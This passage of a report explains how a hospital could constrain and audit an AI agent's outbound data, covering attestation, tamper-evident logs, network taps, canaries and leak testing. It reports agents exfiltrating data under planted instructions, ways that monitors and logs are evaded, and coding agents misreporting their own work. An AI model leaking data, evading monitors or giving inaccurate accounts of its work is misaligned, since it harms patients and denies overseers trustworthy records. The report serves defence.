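*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill this gap for agents on the large shared computers that research institutes use. The threat it addresses is an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Such an agent can send data out inside its normal encrypted requests to an outside model, so neither the access controls nor the network filters detect the leak.

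The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of what its task requires: which files it may open, which servers it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. Software on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system. Every second, the software sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a machine can't withhold its reports. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, revokes its file access, suspends it or shuts it down.

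The researchers ran four attacks, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them in about half a second.

| Where the attack came from | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|
| A poisoned file in shared storage | 68 bytes |
| Another user's job on the same machine | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Several agents working together | 503 bytes |

Detection took half a second because the attacks began midway through each one-second reporting interval. With reports every ten seconds, it took five seconds. The amounts of data are small because the test attacks sent little, but 50 bytes is still more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes. An agent with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send about 125 megabytes in a full second.

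AEGIS therefore limits a leak but doesn't prevent it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A closed network is much stronger evidence that no route out exists. AEGIS would suit a hospital that has to use an outside model and can't close the connection to it.

The profile is the other weak point. When the researchers reduced it to a list of permitted file paths, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks. An agent doesn't violate the profile if it hides data in requests to the permitted model and stays within its data limit. A stricter profile could block legitimate work, and there is little evidence on this. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

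AEGIS also relies on the integrity of the operating system and the software that collects the evidence. Hardware attestation could check both at start-up, so the two methods would work well together, though the researchers haven't tested the combination.

### Inspecting an isolated room

Solvers read settings, and attestation measures software, so neither can find an unrecorded cable or a mobile modem inside a server. Someone therefore has to inspect an air-gapped site in person.

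Apple takes high-resolution images of its servers' components at the factory, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the servers reach the data centre, several teams check them again, using records from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple watches. Phones require a certificate, which a server gets only after these checks.

A hospital can do a simpler version:

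- follow every cable to both ends and compare the result with the network plan;
- open each server and compare it with photographs from the day of delivery, looking for wireless cards and unfamiliar boards;
- check that the fibre of the data diode runs only inward;
- close unused ports with numbered seals and record the numbers.

At least one inspector should come from outside the department that runs the servers, since people tend to overlook changes they made themselves.

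An inspection shows what was in the room that day. Seals and a record of who entered provide evidence about the days between inspections, which matters because an attacker can install a memory device like DDRop's in minutes. Inspectors may also miss a small implant. Apple limits the damage from a missed implant by letting only a small group of servers decrypt each request, so one compromised server can decrypt only a small share of the traffic. The hospital can't do this if it has only one server, so it depends more on keeping intruders out of the server room.

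### Sharing a fact without the record

Some outside requests can be answered with a single fact. Suppose a transport company's stretchers carry at most 120 kilograms, and its booking agent needs to know whether a patient is within the limit. The hospital's agent could send the patient's weight or the whole record. It could instead reply "yes", but the company would then have to trust a language model that may have made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

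A zero-knowledge proof lets the company check that a statement about a number is true without learning the number. Gopalakrishna built such a system for agents. It starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the weight, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a structure in which certain calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The random number hides the weight, and the hospital can't later open the same commitment to a different weight. The company can calculate a commitment to the remaining margin by itself:

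120G − C = (120 − v)G − rH

The hospital's software then proves that both v and 120 − v lie between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, for an agreed n. If the patient weighed 130 kilograms, 120 − v would be −10. In this arithmetic, −10 wraps around to a number far above the range, so the software couldn't produce a valid proof.

For 32-bit numbers, the paper reports a 608-byte proof that takes 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check. Those figures match the paper's measurements for a single range. A limit like this needs two ranges, so a complete proof would be slightly larger and slower, but still fast enough for an agent to use in the middle of a task.

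The hospital has to fix the permitted questions in advance. If the company could choose any limit, it could halve the range each time and find a weight between 0 and 255 kilograms in eight questions. In Gopalakrishna's system, only people with a signing key can add or change a question. This also prevents a compromised agent from replacing a strict limit with a loose one.

A bigger problem is that the proof covers the committed number, which may not match the patient's record. An agent could commit to 110 kilograms for a patient who weighs 130, and the proof would still be valid. The simplest remedy is to have the records system create the proof, so the agent never handles the weight. The records system can also sign the commitment.

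Attestation offers another remedy. The program that reads the record runs in a trusted execution environment, and its signed statement includes this value:

hash(commitment ∥ question ∥ version ∥ random number ∥ action)

The proof in turn includes a hash of the signed statement, which prevents an attacker from combining a valid proof from one program with a valid attestation from another. Both contain the same random number, so neither can be older than the request.

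Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation authority, whose secret key anyone could work out. The tests show that the steps fit together but not that the system is secure on real hardware. The protected program also needs its own encrypted connection to the records system, or the host machine could give it a false weight. If a nurse typed the wrong weight into the record, the proof will still be valid even if the stretcher is overloaded.

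The proof doesn't hide the question either, so a request about dialysis transport already reveals something about the patient. The method also doesn't work for judgements, such as whether a letter contains more history than a cardiologist needs, because nobody can write that as a limit on a number. The paper cites a time of about 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model ran correctly on one input, and even that proof would not show that the model's answer was right.

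## Showing that nothing crossed the boundary

Once the agent is working, the hospital also has to show what left. Suppose it wants to claim that between January and March 2027, nothing crossed the boundary over the network except letters that a doctor had released. The agent's own account is the easiest evidence to get, but it is almost useless.

### Why the agent's word doesn't count

While a fake personal doctor built by Check Point Research was leaking a patient's details, ChatGPT told the user that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. This wasn't necessarily a lie, because the model's context didn't show the network traffic.

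Agents also misreport their own work, even though they could have checked it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a review of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. The hospital can't give a regulator an answer that changes when someone challenges it.

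The harness's log can be false, even though it seems more reliable because ordinary code writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then gave one harness a tamper-evident log and made the harness write false entries in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The log passed its integrity check all 28 times, because the check shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them.

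Records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps like this appeared in the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs, mostly for the same reason, and each record looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't help much either. The researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked three language models to spot the changes. The model that best separated altered records from clean ones caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. A panel of people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

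A second record, made outside the harness, worked far better. Dai and colleagues put a logging proxy between the harness and the model, and separately logged every program that started and every file that changed. They then used code to compare these logs with the harness's record, looking for entries that appeared in only one. On 84 runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

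Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failing test results to passing ones before the model received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The log of the programs themselves exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result. Similarly, a hospital harness could report to the model that a letter went to the cardiologist but send it somewhere else, so the hospital needs a record made where the letter leaves.

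### One exit and two records

An egress record is complete only if nothing can leave without an entry. The hospital could build one like this:

1. Every released letter goes through a single machine at the edge of the boundary, the release gateway. The routers drop all other outgoing traffic.
2. Before the gateway passes anything on, it logs the time, the recipient, the number of bytes, a full copy of what it is sending and the doctor's approval.
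3. The gateway adds to each entry a hash that also covers the entry before it.
4. Every hour, the gateway gives the latest hash to an outside auditor.
5. A network tap, a device that copies everything passing along a cable, sits just outside the gateway. A different team runs it and compares its copy with the log.

The hashes form a chain, like the measurements in attestation. If someone changes the fortieth entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But an attacker who controls the whole log can change the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore warns that a log the operator keeps in its own systems still requires trust in the operator. An outside copy of the latest hash, called an anchor, makes it possible to detect changes to any entry written before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests keeping the anchor in storage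 that forbids changes or in a public log. With hourly anchors, an attacker could still rewrite up to an hour of entries without being detected.

None of this reveals when the gateway failed to write an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, states that completeness is not among its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better signatures can't solve the problem. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent two approved emails. In the other, it also sent a third, unapproved email and left it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both, so nobody can confirm from it that every email was approved. The auditor needs a record that differs between the two histories and that the audited party doesn't write.

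The tap provides that record. Traffic on the cable with no matching log entry may be a leak, while a log entry with no matching traffic means a delivery failed or the log is false. The comparison has to include name lookups and any other small exchanges. In the ChatGPT leak, the patient's details were sent out in name lookups, so a log of only web and mail connections would not have shown the leak.

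The two teams should match each connection separately, not just compare daily totals. Packet headers and resent packets make the totals differ, so the teams would have to allow for a small difference, which could hide exfiltrated data. If the hospital sends 100 megabytes a day and tolerates a 1% difference, the unexplained megabyte could hold 500 letters of 2,000 characters. The teams also need to know that the tap covers every cable out of the boundary, which they can establish only by inspection and the reachability analysis.

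The hash chain itself needs little storage or processing time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures of about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for hash-chained logs of agent actions. If the hospital also logged what its agent does inside the boundary, 10,000 sessions a day with 1,000 events each would produce about five gigabytes of logs a day. Full copies of the letters and the traffic captured by the tap would need extra space.

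### What encryption hides

The gateway encrypts letters before they cross the internet, so the tap's copy shows the size, time and destination of each connection but not the text. An auditor can confirm that 40 kilobytes went to the cardiologist's hospital but can't confirm that the data was the letter in the log. With current encryption methods, the auditor can decrypt the tap's copy later only if the gateway has saved each connection's temporary key. The sending hospital could save these keys, store them apart from the tap's copy and let the auditor decrypt a random selection of connections.

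Encryption before the gateway is a bigger problem. If a letter arrives as an encrypted attachment, the gateway can log every byte, but the auditor won't be able to read the letter. The hospital should configure the gateway to refuse any file it can't open. Even readable text could hide a signal in its wording, and that signal needs a separate limit, measured in bits.

### A log full of patient data

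A complete egress record contains every letter the hospital has sent, so it is one of the most valuable targets for a thief in the building. Like the agent's other logs, it has to stay inside the boundary, and only the hashes should go to the outside auditor.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and can disclose one entry to an auditor without revealing the others. The software in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of an entry after a set period but keeps the hash, the decision and a note of the erasure. The chain can still be verified, so the hospital can delete a patient's letter and later prove that it made a decision about that letter at a particular time.

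A hash can reveal the original text if that text has few possible versions. The hospital's booking form had only 450, so anyone could quickly hash them all and see which one matched. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as in the sealed commitment to a patient's weight.

Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the check. The hospital could permanently keep the sizes, times and destinations recorded at the tap and delete the copied traffic after the monthly comparison. It then could not re-examine the contents of an old transfer if a suspicion arose later.

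### VeriWeave Govern and the reason for each transfer

The gateway's log shows what data left. An auditor will also want to know why the hospital allowed it, so the hospital needs a record of its decisions.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a system, published in September, that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes each action in fixed fields, including the operation, the resource, the purpose and whether data would go outside. It also submits evidence, such as a signed approval. Ordinary code compares the proposal with the organisation's rules and makes one of three decisions:

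- **Deny**, if any matching rule forbids the action, whatever the other rules permit.
- **Review**, if a rule requires a person's decision, evidence is missing, or no rule covers the action.
- **Allow**, in all other cases.

The audit record contains the rules that matched, the reasons for the decision, an assessment of each piece of evidence and a hash of the rules in force at the time. An auditor can run an old proposal through the old rules and should get the same decision. If the hospital tightened its rules in February, the auditor could still check a January letter against January's rules.

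VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Those cases used the same kind of rules that VeriWeave was built to enforce, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A second test used 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, which two people also judged. They agreed on every case and would have allowed 80 of the actions, but VeriWeave sent 30 of those 80 to a person for review. In a hospital, that would add many needless approvals. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a language model working without VeriWeave, made the same decision as the two people in 146 cases and also allowed nothing it shouldn't have. But a model's decision is harder to reproduce later than one made by a fixed rule.

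VeriWeave's main limitation for the hospital's claim is that it records a decision about a proposed action and doesn't watch the network. If a faulty mail tool attached the patient's whole file to an approved letter, the audit record would still look correct. The approval therefore has to specify exactly what the doctor approved, including the recipient and a hash of the letter, so the gateway can compare both with what it is about to send.

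The approval also shouldn't come from the agent's own software. Zhao describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each emailed attachment on a separate server. One email went to a press address after someone had apparently clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server held no approval. Only the agent's interface recorded the click, so it didn't count, and the email disproved the firm's claim that a person approves every attachment.

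### Fake patients

These records cover only known exits. A canary is a fake record or password that has no legitimate reason to appear anywhere else, so it can reveal a leak through an exit nobody knew about. The hospital could add invented patients to its records system and watch for their names, phone numbers and email addresses outside.

If a share f of all records is fake and a thief takes n records at random, the chance that the stolen set includes at least one fake is:

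P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Canary records are a reasonable check against bulk theft but nearly useless against a planted instruction that steals one file. If 1% of the records are fake, a theft of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one fake, and a theft of 300 has a 95% chance. The chance is 1% for a single record, and even lower for the hospital's agent, because it opens the record of a real patient whom a doctor has chosen.

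Including a fake is also not the same as detecting the theft. Somebody has to call the invented phone number, try the invented password or recognise the name in a file for sale. If each stolen fake has a chance q of coming to the hospital's attention, independently of the others, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, the chance of detecting a theft of 300 records falls from 95% to 26%, and it returns to 95% only if the thief takes about 3,000. A buyer who wants one politician's records will never use the fake ones. Three months with no sign of a leak is therefore weak evidence that no data left, although a single email to an invented patient would be strong evidence that some did.

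Fake passwords usually reveal theft better than fake patient records because a thief has a reason to try them, and any attempt to log in with one sets off an alarm. Fake records also create work for a hospital, which must make them look real to a thief but keep them out of appointment lists and disease statistics. The hospital must also store the list of fakes where the agent can't read it.

### Tests that find no leak

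The hospital can also attack its own system. It could run the agent on invented records, plant hostile instructions in the files and check whether anything reaches an outside server.

Suppose 300 such tests produce no leak. If the true chance of a leak in each test were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

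p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. That still allows 100 leaks a day in 10,000 sessions like the tests.

| Tests without a leak | Highest compatible leak rate | Leaks this would allow in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Most real sessions contain no attack. If one in 1,000 did, the 1% limit would allow about one leak every ten days. Many security results rest on fewer tests than this. In the eBay experiment with hostile web pages, the allowlist let nothing out in 30 runs, but that result alone is compatible with a leak rate of almost 10%. The better reason to trust an allowlist is that its code blocks every unlisted address.

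The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future attacks. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single test than to 300. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests left out. In 84 runs with fixed rules, the checks built by Dai and colleagues caught all 19 invented entries. The researchers then gave a language model the rules of the checks and asked it to slip false entries past them. The model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 of its attempts with this trick succeeded. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but no statistical limit from the earlier tests would have predicted the weakness.

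Testing should continue after the agent is deployed, with attackers who learn from their failures. OpenAI does this in its research systems by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and break through the boundaries, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The hospital also has to test whether it would notice a leak. An engineer could connect a spare line during a planned exercise, send a harmless marked file around the gateway and see whether the comparison with the tap raises an alarm. If it doesn't, the clean results so far are very weak evidence that nothing leaked.

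### A sample evidence file

The hospital can collect its evidence in one file, with a grade for each claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes a similar document, the safety case, as a structured argument about risk based on evidence. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal, because it is harder to make such arguments rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

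In the table below, "proved" means the claim follows by logic or mathematics from the stated inputs, "measured" means someone observed it, and "assumed" means the hospital relies on it without direct evidence. The events and figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The network settings contain no route out except the gateway | A solver's result for every version of the settings | Proved, for the services in the model |
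| The real network matches the model | Inspections on 4 January and 31 March | Measured on those days, assumed between them |
| The agent's machine started with the approved software | A signed attestation from every start | Measured, assuming nobody has the chip's signing key |
| Nobody changed the gateway's log afterwards | The hash chain and the auditor's hourly anchors | Proved, assuming the hash function is sound, except for the last hour |
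| The log contains every transfer | A match with the tap, connection by connection | Measured, except for 40 minutes on 9 February |
| A doctor released every letter | An approval that names each recipient and the letter's hash | Measured |
| Planted instructions don't get data out | 300 varied attacks with no leak | Measured: at most about 1% for attacks like these |
| Nobody is using stolen records | No sign of any fake patient or password | Measured, but weak |
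| The wording of the letters contains no hidden signals | None | Assumed |
| Staff carried nothing out | Entry records and training | Assumed |

The two proved claims are about the settings and the log. They do not prove that no data left the hospital, because an unrecorded cable could bypass both. The comparison with the tap is the most direct evidence for the hospital's claim, but it is an incomplete measurement.

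On 9 February, the tap lost power for 40 minutes. The gateway's log for that period is intact and contains nothing unusual, but it couldn't show traffic that went around the gateway. Zhao proposes three verdicts for such claims. A claim is contradicted if one exception is proven, and supported only if independent records cover every relevant action and each action complies. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. By this rule, the hospital's claim is supported for the rest of the three months and undecidable for those 40 minutes, unless the gap is covered by another record that the gateway's team doesn't control, such as a traffic counter on the internet provider's side. The hospital should report the gap even if everyone is fairly sure nothing happened.

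The file also shows where more money would help. A second tap with its own power supply would prevent another gap like the one in February. More canaries would add little, and the claim about wording cannot be proved at any budget while the agent writes free text.

### What standard audits leave out

Hospitals and their suppliers already pay for security audits, but these answer different questions.

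For the fuller form of a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described worked over a period, usually by examining samples. This works well for finding routine failures but can easily miss rare ones. If one of 10,000 transfers was improper and the auditor checks 25 at random, the chance of finding it is 0.25%. A certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard, confirms that an organisation has a working system for managing security risks. Neither assessment includes an attempt to account for all the data that left the organisation.

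NIST, the US standards agency, is more specific in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Its boundary protection control, SC-7, requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at its outer connections. Optional additions include refusing traffic by default, sending it through proxies and running regular exfiltration tests. A separate control, SC-31, requires an analysis of covert channels and an estimate of how much they could carry. These cover much of what the hospital needs. But NIST's standard selections of controls leave out both the exfiltration tests and the covert channel analysis, even for the most sensitive systems, so a supplier can meet the standard selection without doing either. The controls also don't require anyone to reconcile an agent's log with a record made by somebody else.

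Newer rules for AI focus on logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, a requirement that applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A draft internet standard for agent identities requires tamper-evident logs, but its minimum fields include the action requested and not details such as the recipient. A log entry could therefore meet the minimum by recording that a letter was sent, but not where. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more detail, including the inputs to each tool, but leaves the organisation that runs the agent to protect the logs, so the hospital would be responsible for protecting evidence about itself.

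Accountants can also examine a claim the client has written, under an international standard called ISAE 3000, if the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The hospital could submit its claim about January to March this way. It would have to agree with the accountant on what counts as an exception before either opened the logs. It would also have to arrange for the tap and the anchors before January, because nobody can create those records afterwards.
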